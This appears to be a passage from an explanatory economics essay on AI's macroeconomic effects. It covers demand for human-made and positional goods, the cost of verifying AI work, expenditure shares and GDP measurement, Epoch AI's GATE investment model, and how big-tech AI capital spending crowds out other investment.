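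This is a harder test for Imas than the surveys, but a narrow one. An AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment compares a person directing an AI with an AI alone. A player also has little chance to feel any connection with the designer of a one-minute game. Imas's own experiment with Graelin Mandel used physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the price bidders paid by 44 percent for a human-made print and 21 percent for an AI-made one. People may therefore pay for human work in a unique object but not in a file that anyone can copy. None of these experiments covers nursing, teaching or therapy, where far more money is at stake, and Imas told Patel that economists don't have the data to say which jobs are relational.

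### Positional goods

A good is positional if its value lies in others not having it. For example, people may bid more for a single print partly because nobody else has one. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, found that people offer more for a good when the experimenters bar others from getting it. Imas reports that offers roughly doubled, even though the product was the same, the buyers were anonymous and exclusion was random.

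Growth can't increase the supply of positional goods, such as the highest house on a hill. If ten families want that house and all their incomes grow tenfold, they can all bid ten times as much, and the same family gets it. A superintelligence could build the other nine families better houses, but only one house can be the highest. It might also invent new games and clubs in which more people could rank first, but that would help only if people cared about the new rankings as much as the old ones.

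Some services work in a similar way. If both sides in a lawsuit double their legal work, neither gains much. Trammell calls these "contest goods" and also counts weapons, cybersecurity and marketing among them. Spending on them could stay high however cheap they became, because each side wants more than its rival has. But machines can supply nearly all of them, so competition for rank need not create demand for human workers. Rich people might also compete over who owns the most companies or data centres instead of who employs the most tailors.

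### Checking the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking work will stay expensive after doing it has become cheap. In their model, each task *i* has a cost of automation, *c<sub>A</sub>*, and a cost of verification, *c<sub>H</sub>*:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{H_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_i}{S}$$

*H<sub>i</sub>* is the complexity of the task, *K<sub>C</sub>* is compute, and *A* and *K<sub>IP</sub>* are public and private knowledge. For checking, *w* is the expert's wage, *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time until it is clear whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience.

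Doubling compute halves the cost of doing a task but leaves the cost of checking it unchanged. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show, and whoever approved it is responsible all that time. Experienced people can often spot a mistake sooner, but they charge more. An expert who checks twice as fast for three times the wage makes checking 50 percent more expensive.

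A firm saves money by automating a task if *c<sub>A</sub>* is below the wage. Checking is affordable if *c<sub>H</sub>* is below what the firm will pay for safety. This gives four kinds of work:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

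Catalini and colleagues worry most about the Runaway Risk Zone, where a firm can profit from using AI that nobody has checked while others bear much of the risk. They expect this zone to grow as compute gets cheaper. There may also be fewer people able to check AI, because AI is taking over the entry-level jobs where people become experts by doing routine work.

They conclude that society's capacity to check work strictly caps the value of AI, but their production function has no such cap. It combines measurable work, which includes checked AI work, with human judgement in a Cobb–Douglas formula, so more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If the two have equal weight, a hundredfold increase in measurable work raises effective labour tenfold without any more human judgement. A strict cap would require an elasticity of substitution between the two below one, or enough damage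 from unchecked AI to cancel the gains.

AI can do some of the checking itself. Computers already verify mathematical proofs cheaply, and a superintelligence could turn more kinds of judgement into tests a machine can run. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. This objection is serious for business strategy or medical advice but weaker for formal proofs.

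Accountability can remain scarce even when AI's answers are almost certainly right. A company pays its lawyer partly to have someone who will answer for mistakes. Taking on that responsibility requires money and legal standing, but it may not require much human work. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell guarantees for what AI does. If so, the reward for accountability would go largely to whoever has the capital to cover the losses.

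### Permission

Laws can keep a service scarce even when no technical obstacles remain. Imas told Patel that licensing and similar rules will keep people in jobs such as law even where clients don't care whether a person does the work. If a state limits the number of licences, a licence earns rent, as do well-connected sites, patents and copyrights.

Drug trials limit how quickly new drugs become available, partly for legal reasons and partly for physical ones. A superintelligence could propose drugs that fail less often. It could shorten the wait for results only if regulators accepted other evidence, such as a simulation of the body, and they would first have to check whether such simulations were reliable.

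Governments could remove many of these limits quickly, unlike a shortage of power stations. Trammell expects the limits to be temporary because societies that give more work to AI will outcompete those that don't. But the limits may last a long time, since people protected by a licence usually vote and lobby to keep it.

### Could human-made goods sustain a large part of the economy?

Trammell's essay gives a simple case in which they could. Suppose people's satisfaction is

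$$u = N\left(1 - e^{-K/N}\right) + \left(1 - e^{-L}\right)$$

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods, *L* is the amount of human-made goods and *N* is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give. Start with *K* and *N* at 10 and *L* at 1. Human-made goods then get 9 percent of spending. Nobody needs them to live well, but people tire of ever more machine-made goods, while the supply of human-made goods stays fixed. The middle column of the table shows what happens if machines only make more of the same things:

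| Machine-made goods, compared with the start | Human share of spending, with no new kinds of goods | Human share of spending, if new goods raise *N* in step with *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 9% | 9% |
| 5 times | 52% | 2% |
| 10 times | 99% | 1% |

Trammell thinks the right-hand column is closer to what will happen. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. But inventors came up with new goods, such as cars and smartphones, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. The whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector is 1.1 percent of GDP, and its wages are less than 0.6 percent of GDP. AI would speed up the invention of new goods.

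Human-made goods also compete for people's time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines provide something much better to do that evening, people may skip the concert even if the ticket is free.

Imas replies that cheap factory goods displaced craftspeople when most households were still poor, and that richer households may choose differently. Besides singing, the relational sector also includes care, education and hospitality, which employ nearly 50 million Americans. But Trammell points out that we are hundreds of times richer than people were in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on performers. We can't learn what people will buy in a much richer future from what billionaires buy today, because billionaires can only choose among things that already exist. The experiments on games and art prints have the same weakness, because they compare people with AI at making familiar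 products.

Imas claims less than the middle column shows, allowing that workers' share of income may fall and arguing only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. This is plausible for decades, particularly in care, where patients may want company as much as treatment. It becomes less likely if much of the new wealth never reaches consumers. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which uses it to build data centres. Those data centres need workers today, but if robots could build and run them, the money could go into machines and back to their owners without anyone paying for a person's time.

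## Which sectors grow, and what would GDP show?

A sector can produce far more than before and still become a smaller part of the economy. If its price falls by 90 percent and people buy five times as much, its revenue halves. Its size here means its expenditure share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Cheap AI would shrink some sectors' shares in this way and raise others. This would also change GDP growth, which weights each sector's growth by its share.

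### The expenditure-share rule

Suppose households spend 10 percent of their money on advice from lawyers, accountants and tutors, and AI makes that advice a hundred times cheaper. What happens to the 10 percent depends on ε, here the elasticity of substitution between advice and everything else. When advice becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other goods, people buy about ε percent more of it relative to those goods. Spending is price times quantity, so

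$$\frac{p_1q_1}{p_2q_2} = c\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}$$

where good 1 is advice, good 2 is everything else and *c* reflects people's tastes. The ratio starts at 10/90, or 0.11. If ε is 0.5, the hundredfold price fall multiplies it by 0.01<sup>0.5</sup>, which is a tenth, and the share drops to about 1 percent. If ε is 1.5, the price fall multiplies the ratio by ten, and the share rises to about 53 percent. The table keeps total spending and other prices unchanged:

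| Elasticity of substitution | Share of spending on advice | Advice bought, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 11 times |
| 1 | 10% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | 53% | 526 times |
| 2 | 92% | 917 times |

If ε is 0.5, people get eleven times as much advice, while the advice sector loses nearly nine tenths of its revenue. If ε is 1.5, they cut spending on everything else from 90 percent of their budget to 47 percent. Few households would give up nearly half their food, housing and travel for more tax advice. They might do so for something that replaces many other goods, such as entertainment good enough to substitute for trips and restaurant meals. Coey points out that companies have a strong incentive to invent such substitutes when one sector's output is cheap and another's is expensive, so ε may rise over time.

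### What people buy as they get richer

The rule leaves out income, which also changes what people buy. The nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel noticed that richer households spend more on food, but a smaller share of their income on it. Economists call this Engel's law (Tuttle and Kuhns 2016, *Percent of Income Spent on Food Falls as Income Rises*).

It still holds. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026), the poorest fifth of American households spent 33 percent of their before-tax income on food in 2024, the middle fifth 12.2 percent and the richest fifth 6.4 percent. The richest fifth had about sixteen times the income of the poorest and spent three times as much on food. These households face similar prices, so most of the difference comes from income. (Some low-income households are students, or retired people living on savings, which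 exaggerates the contrast.)

The income elasticity, η, measures how many percent more of a good people buy when their income rises 1 percent. For a good with a small share of spending, the two effects roughly multiply:

$$\frac{s'}{s} \approx \left(\frac{p'}{p}\right)^{1-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{y'}{y}\right)^{\eta-1}$$

Here *s* is the share, *p* the relative price and *y* real income. Suppose AI makes advice a hundred times cheaper and also triples incomes. With ε at 0.5, advice gets about 1.9 percent of spending if η is 1.5, and about 0.6 percent if η is 0.4. Either way, the price effect is much larger than the income effect. Income matters more for a service that AI does not make cheaper. If η is 1.5, tripling incomes alone would raise that service's share by about 70 percent, and Baumol's cost disease could raise it further.

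### Food and computing

In 1909, Americans spent 43 percent of their incomes on food and each bought 3,400 calories' worth a day, including waste, according to *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* They now spend 11 percent and buy about 3,900 calories. The USDA Economic Research Service puts food spending at 9.7 percent of disposable income in 2025.

The early and late figures come from different sources, so the comparison is rough, but other data show the same decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food* (2006) reports that food fell from 42.5 percent of household spending in 1901 to 13.1 percent in 2002–03. *In The Long Run* (Clauson 2006) reports a fall from 23.4 percent of disposable income in 1929 to 9.9 percent in 2005.

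Food's share of income in the United States fell from 17.5 percent in 1960 to 9.8 percent in 2011, both because food became cheaper to produce and because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer (Engel's law). Over that period, real food spending per person rose 33 percent while real income per person rose 141 percent, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising incomes in the last 50 years* (2012).

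Farming became very productive, and most of the money Americans spend on food now goes to work other than farming. Between 1997 and 2025, the share of income they spent on food at home fell from 6.1 to 4.8 percent, while the share spent on eating out rose from 4.3 to 4.9 percent. Of a typical dollar spent on American-produced food in 2024, 38.6 cents went to restaurants and other food services, and 5.8 cents to growing crops and raising livestock. Legal bills could change in the same way. If the analysis became almost free, most of the fee could go to paying someone to meet the client and take responsibility.

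Computing held its share much better. A chart in Jones's May 2026 slides shows information technology staying between about 3 and 4.5 percent of American value added from 1985 to 2025, while computing power grew enormously. Jones attributes the small share to prices falling as fast as use spread.

Under the expenditure-share rule, if computing had become a thousand times cheaper, with ε at 0.5 and no new uses, its share would have shrunk from 4.5 percent to 0.15 percent. The actual share stayed at least twenty times higher. Two reasons are that the sector also sells programming and support, which did not become a thousand times cheaper, and that people kept finding new uses for computers, from spreadsheets to streaming films, each of which raised *c* in the formula. Demand for any one use may therefore have resembled demand for food, even though the sector as a whole did not shrink much.

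### Do AI services resemble food or computing?

AI revenue is growing faster than either comparison suggests. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from a rate of $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024 to $105 billion a year in August 2026. It puts the whole generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy.

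These figures are run rates, which extrapolate recent sales to a full year. Anthropic reported a run rate of about 81 billion dollars at the end of October 2026, but its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was 33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full amount the customer pays as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue is 50 billion dollars by its own method and 70 billion by Anthropic's, as Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

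Under either method, revenue has soared while prices have collapsed, which suggests that the price elasticity of demand is far above 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts this for AI because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. Economists call this the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource.

Direct estimates of the price elasticity are lower. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) find short-run elasticities just above one. In the later journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 1.1, a fall that large would only double spending. The long-run elasticity may be higher, since firms need time to redesign their work, but much of the fiftyfold rise in revenue probably came from AI doing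 new things and from more people trying it. Coding agents, for example, may have reached a critical level of ability in late 2025, as You and Bye suggest.

AI companies' revenue can also grow rapidly while cognitive work shrinks as a share of the economy. AI may be a near-perfect substitute for a person on a given task, so AI companies win more business as their prices fall. But demand for the task itself may behave like demand for food, in that people buy only a little more when the price falls, so total spending drops.

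Suppose cognitive work gets a third of all spending today, and AI eventually does all of it at a hundredth of the cost. Cognitive work's share would fall to about 5 percent if ε is 0.5, but rise to 83 percent if ε is 1.5. Even in the first case, AI companies could grow from a thousandth of the economy to almost a twentieth. We can't tell from their current revenue which case is more likely, because they start from such a small share that they would grow rapidly in both.

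### How sector growth adds up to GDP growth

Real GDP growth is approximately the average growth of all sectors, weighted by their shares:

$$g = \sum_i s_i\,g_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is a sector's share and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the growth of its real output. A small sector can still matter if it grows fast enough. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, report that software-producing industries make up only about 6 percent of the American economy outside farming. Yet they contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth after 2017.

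The AI companies are still too small to have such an effect through their own sales. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by 75 billion dollars in the first eight months of 2026. Even if all of that had been new American value added, it would have equaled about a quarter of a percent of a 30-trillion-dollar economy. So it is not surprising that GDP growth looked ordinary in the first half of the year, at annual rates of 2.5 percent in the first quarter and 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP Price Index* (2026).

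If AI-made goods later become a large part of spending, a different effect can hold growth down. Statisticians update the weights as prices change, so with ε below 1, a sector loses weight as it gets cheaper. Coey's economy of houses and code shows what this does to measured growth. Say each good starts with half of spending, ε is 0.5, and the number of workers is fixed. Programmers' productivity grows by a continuous 30 percent a year, and builders' productivity never changes:

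| Year | Code's share of spending | GDP growth | Real GDP | Output of code | Output of houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.5% | 2.7 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.4% | 3.6 | 38 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.3% | 3.9 | 178 | 2.0 |

By year 30 the news would report stagnation, even though programmers' productivity is rising as fast as ever and real incomes are almost four times their original level. Growth slows because nearly everyone now builds houses, and builders are not becoming more productive.

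The answer also depends on which prices statisticians use. Output grows 90-fold by year 30 if measured at the prices of year 0, when code was expensive, but only doubles if measured at the prices of year 30. The table's figure of 3.9 comes from updating the weights continuously. American statisticians do something similar by linking comparisons between neighbouring periods.

### Is GDP then the wrong measure?

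Coey argues that in such a world people should stop worrying about GDP growth. Zero growth in today's economy means that little is improving, but in the houses-and-code economy it means that one sector's output has become so abundant that further improvement hardly raises GDP. Coey thinks it is more useful to ask which sectors AI will change, by how much, and how important they are to people's lives.

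A defender of GDP can reply that the weights shrink for a good reason. People buy a good until one more unit is worth only its price to them, so when the price is very low, they hardly value having more. The first piece of software that runs a household's accounts may be worth a lot, and the hundredth very little. GDP counts each addition at its price at the time, so early gains count for more than later ones. In the example, people have 178 times as much code by year 30, but someone facing the prices of year 0 would need only 3.9 times the original income to be as well off, which matches the growth in GDP.

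This reply justifies using the level of GDP after thirty years of growth, but the growth rate in year 30 alone would still mislead anyone who had not seen the earlier years. Coey accepts in a footnote that cumulative growth is a reasonable guide to living standards, but only if rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions. Engel's law shows that they do not. The objection is correct, though it does not establish whether GDP overstates or understates the gain.

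Slow growth does not always hide a huge gain, either. Coey's simplest version assumes that people want houses and code in fixed proportions, so they end up with exactly twice as much of each, however good programmers become. With ε at 0.5, the largest possible gain is fourfold if code starts with half of spending, but only about 23 percent if it starts with a tenth. For the hidden gain to be much larger, AI would have to provide things whose value prices do not reflect.

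GDP might well understate the gains from superintelligence. Discussing Jones's essay, Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based research could give people now alive several more decades of healthy life. GDP would include what they spent on the drugs that made this possible, but not the value of the extra years. It also handles wholly new goods poorly, because they have no earlier price to compare with.

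### How national accounts record AI

National accounts are the rules and tables from which statisticians calculate GDP. They have no separate category for AI, so its effect on GDP depends on who buys it and what for:

| What happens | How the accounts usually treat it | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A person pays for a chatbot subscription | Consumption | Rises |
| A law firm pays for each use of an AI model | A business cost | None, unless the firm's own output rises |
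| An AI company trains a model for its own use | Investment in software or research | Rises |
| A data centre buys imported chips | Investment, minus imports | About zero |
| A company reorganises its work around AI | Mostly an ordinary expense | None |
| A person uses a free chatbot | No purchase | None |

When a law firm pays for AI, the payment counts towards the AI company's output, not the law firm's. Bontadini and colleagues argue that this hides how much AI other industries use. The law firm is in effect renting capital, but the accounts record that capital only in the owner's industry. AI producers therefore appear to use more capital than they do, and their customers appear to use less. The two errors roughly cancel in the economy-wide total, as long as AI companies do not earn large profits from market power.

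Total GDP does come out too low if the law firm uses the same AI service to build something lasting, such as its own contract-checking model. That is investment, but firms usually record the service fees as current costs. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules fixes some cases. If a firm rents dedicated cloud hardware on a long contract and bears the operating risk, the hardware now counts as the firm's own investment. The revision also clarifies that a software licence lasting a year or more is an asset of the firm that holds it. Neither rule covers ordinary pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI.

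Statisticians generally value software that a company makes for its own use at what it cost to produce. A training run that costs a billion dollars therefore adds about a billion dollars to measured investment, whether it produces a breakthrough or a failure. If the model turns out to be worth a hundred times its cost, the extra value appears in the accounts only later, through sales and profits.

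Real GDP also depends on how statisticians measure AI prices. Using 21 model releases from March 2023 to March 2026, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price per token fell 24.5 percent a year, or 38.5 percent after adjusting for model quality. With so few releases, the quality-adjusted figure could be anywhere from 14 to 56 percent. An index that ignored quality would miss about 14 percentage points of AI's real growth each year. This would understate annual GDP growth by 0.07 points if AI sold to consumers or counted as investment made up half a percent of GDP, and by 1.4 points if it made up 10 percent. For AI that businesses buy as a current cost, the error mostly attributes growth to the wrong industry.

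Free services are harder to correct for because they have no price. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free. If advertisers pay for a service, their payments are part of the cost of what they sell, so the service enters GDP indirectly. If subscribers or investors cover the cost, GDP does not count what free users receive as consumption.

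Suppose a household that used to pay a tax adviser 500 dollars a year switches to a free chatbot. The national accounts show 500 dollars less spending on tax advice and nothing for the chatbot. If the household spends the money on restaurant meals and the adviser finds work in the restaurant, GDP stays about the same, even though the household now has both the advice and the meals. If the household saves the money and the adviser finds no other work, GDP falls by 500 dollars, although the household gets as much tax advice as before.

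## How much investment would AI absorb, and at whose expense?

Data centres, chips and power stations use workers, materials and money that an economy could use elsewhere. If AI can replace workers, the amount worth investing in it could be many times what companies spend now, and other spending would have to fall to free up those resources.

### Machines that no longer wait for workers

A company buys machines until the last one only just covers its user cost, which is the return investors require plus the value the machine loses each year. Suppose a parcel company buys vans for 50,000 dollars each, its investors want 10 percent a year and a van loses 20 percent of its value in a year. Each van has to earn 15,000 dollars a year after running costs. If the company has ten drivers, it stops at ten vans. If vans can do the whole job without drivers, it keeps buying until it runs out of parcels,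 delivery prices fall or investors demand a higher return.

In a Cobb–Douglas economy, firms want capital equal to α/(*r* + δ) times yearly output, where *r* is the required return and δ is the depreciation rate. If the user cost, *r* + δ, is 12 percent and α is one third, that is 2.8 years of output. If AI raised α to two thirds, it would be 5.6 years. Building the difference over twenty years would take about 14 percent of today's output every year, not counting growth or replacement. If machines could do everything, as in the *Y* = *BK* model, investment would stay worthwhile until the required return rose to match what machines earn.

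### What an ideal planner would spend

Epoch AI built a model of how much the world should invest in AI, called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three parts:

- Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient.
- Some of the resulting compute trains AI, which widens the range of tasks it can do. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks.
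- Digital workers, people, ordinary capital and natural resources produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to give people the best consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs extra, so the planner does it gradually.

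Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this planner would have invested about 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. They explain that workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year and that AI could eventually do much of their work. If full automation were worth 50 trillion dollars a year, bringing it forward by six months would be worth 25 trillion.

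In GATE's default simulation, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of them. These results depend on how easily tasks substitute for one another. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, making 30 percent of labour tasks free and moving the workers to other tasks multiplies the economy's effective labour by about 2.5. If this takes five years, effective labour grows 20 percent a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, effective labour is multiplied by 1.7 and grows 11 percent a year over the same period.

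Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model less extreme by adding three obstacles. In this version, investors don't know whether AI will ever do more than 30 percent of tasks, developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who lose their jobs never find new ones. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. The first two obstacles together reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

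Nobody involved takes GATE's exact numbers seriously. Potlogea and Ho think its default forecast for 2027, world growth of 23 percent, is extremely unlikely, and the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were astonished by it. In *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, Ho calls GATE "definitely wrong", though it is hard to tell why. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, gives one likely reason, which is that the model assumes software alone can replace people at every task, when many tasks would also need robots. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, but it leaves out technological progress outside AI too, which would make growth faster.

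The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of chips and software but doubted that the elasticity between human and AI work would stay fixed. An AI that now helps an experienced professional might later replace or supervise them. Golub also pointed out that the model doesn't include the creation of new tasks for people, and that a planner's choices may differ from a market's. Companies ignore the benefits their research brings to others, leading them to invest too little, but they also ignore the dangers it creates for others.

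The five largest American spenders invested 381 billion dollars in 2025, about one sixty-fifth of what GATE's planner would invest. Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally mean that investors see obstacles the model leaves out. The gap also makes GATE's growth forecasts for particular years nearly impossible to test, since they assume spending that did not happen.

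### What companies actually spend

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital expenditure, billions of dollars | Compared with American GDP | Compared with American private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
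| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Spending was flat in 2023, then roughly quintupled in three years. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP during the late-1990s boom.

Planned spending has grown since Wachter and Wachter wrote in June. By the end of October, Amazon planned to spend 220 billion dollars in 2026, Alphabet 195 to 205 billion, Microsoft 170 billion and Meta 135 to 145 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). With the 65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect from Oracle, the total is about 795 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The first four companies spent more than 210 billion dollars in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

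These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment in the United States. They cover the companies' spending worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. But they leave out smaller data centre owners and Elon Musk's xAI, which together spent about 38 billion dollars in 2025. They can also miss projects that a company leases instead of building. Meta, for instance, is paying only a fifth of the 41 billion dollar cost of its new data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then rent.

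Better software could reduce the need for chips. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it did this purely by getting more work out of each chip, people would have to use Muse ten times as much for Meta to need as many chips as before.

### What would justify the spending?

GATE starts with what AI might do and calculates what the world should spend. Wachter and Wachter start with what companies spend and calculate how productive they must expect AI to be. In their model, the AI sector's output is *z*<sup>1−α</sup>*K*<sup>α</sup>, where *z* is its productivity. The amount of capital worth having is then

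$$K^{*} = z\left(\frac{\alpha}{r+\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

so doubling productivity doubles the capital that companies want. If we know how much capital they are adding, we can work out how large a rise in productivity would make it pay.

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year, and that the 155 billion dollars spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out. The companies must then have started with 155/0.25, or 620 billion dollars, of capital. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent 2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor *X*, that spending has to satisfy

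$$2{,}452 = 620\,\big[\,0.25 + (X-1) + 3\times 0.25\,X\,\big]$$

The first term in the brackets replaces one year's wear on the old stock, the second pays for the expansion, and the third replaces three years' wear on the larger stock. The solution is *X* = 2.69. If productivity rises by less than this, some of the investment will lose money.

The answer depends a lot on spending in 2027, for which no company has given formal guidance. If we count only the spending from 2024 to 2026, the same method gives a factor of 2.0. Assuming that the equipment lasts six years instead of four gives 2.3.

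A 2.7-fold rise in productivity adds only about 5 percent to GDP, because the AI sector made up just 3 percent of the economy before the boom. To get larger gains, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a probability of 50 percent:

| Further jumps | Probability | Total added to GDP by about 2030 | AI sector's share of the economy | Yearly AI investment afterwards, billions of dollars |
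|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 441 |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 1,186 |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 3,192 |

These gains come on top of ordinary growth. In the bottom row, AI adds an average of about 8 percentage points a year over seven years.

Only the top row follows from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose odds of 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, and they assumed that later jumps would be as large as the first. In the top row, even if everything the companies spend through 2027 pays off, AI investment then falls by about 60 percent unless productivity jumps again.

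The AI sector's share rises so much partly because the model adds AI output to the output of the rest of the economy, so a unit of AI output is worth as much when it is abundant as when it is scarce. If people treated AI output like food, buying only a little more as it got cheaper, the sector's share could shrink as it became more productive, and GDP would gain less.

The calculation infers what managers appear to believe, and they may be wrong. In the 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Companies in a race may each invest as if they will win, and so together build too much. To test how much this could matter, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity was still 2.0-fold for Amazon and as much as 6.1-fold for Oracle. Companies with market power might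 also hold back investment to keep prices high, in which case they expect more from AI than their spending suggests. Wachter and Wachter write that the investment will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the expected gains never arrive.

### Where would the resources come from?

When AI investment takes resources from other uses, economists say that it crowds them out. A country's private investment has to satisfy

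$$I = (Y - C - G) + M$$

where *Y* is output, *C* is household consumption, *G* is government spending on goods and services, and *M* is imports minus exports. The part in brackets is what the country saves out of its own output. *M* is what it gets from abroad on credit, because foreigners who sell it more than they buy end up owning more of its shares, bonds and other assets.

Suppose AI investment rises from 2.4 to 10 percent of GDP. The table shows four ways to find the extra 7.6 points in an economy roughly like the American one, with all figures in percent of GDP:

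| | Today | Less other investment | Less consumption | More from abroad | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | 2.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other private investment | 15.1 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| Household consumption | 68 | 68 | 60.4 | 68 | 65.5 |
| Government | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Net imports (subtracted) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 5 |

If AI investment came entirely out of other investment, other investment would halve, and the country would soon have worn-out factories and fewer new homes. If it came entirely out of household consumption, households would consume 11 percent less. Foreigners could supply it all only if net imports quadrupled. The world as a whole can't have net imports, so a global boom on GATE's scale has to come out of consumption or other investment. Epoch AI reports that in the model, much of it comes from conventional capital.

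The adjustment is much easier if it is spread over several years of growth. Suppose output grows 3 percent a year. If AI investment reaches 10 percent of GDP in one year, everything else has to shrink by 5 percent. If it takes five years, everything else can still grow by 1.3 percent a year. People would then save more out of rising incomes without cutting their consumption.

### What AI investment has displaced so far

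American households have not yet cut their spending to free resources for AI investment. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Business investment grew 12.7 percent, and investment in information processing equipment grew 37.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that households saved only 4.1 percent of their income in October. GDP growth, which statisticians revised up to 4.3 percent, supplied some of the extra resources. The rest had to come from abroad or from other kinds of investment.

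Much of the equipment for AI came from abroad. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the inflation-adjusted trade deficit reached an annual rate of $1,320 billion, close to the record, mainly because imports of chips and related goods rose sharply. Imported chips reduce crowding out in the United States because foreign factories and workers make them, but constructing data centres and supplying their power requires local workers.

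Signs of a squeeze are clearest in construction. Baker reports that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. Deportations have worsened this shortage. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres squeezed out home building.

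Inflation-adjusted spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that business equipment investment would have fallen in late 2025 without AI. Part of the problem may be that other companies also need computers, and computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter after decades of decline.

Borrowing has also become more expensive. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by about one percentage point in a year, and mortgage rates rose by slightly more. Most observers attribute most of the rise in bond rates to AI, but Baker is not convinced and suggests that investors may expect the central bank to keep rates higher. Baker thinks competition for workers and equipment matters more than interest rates at this stage.

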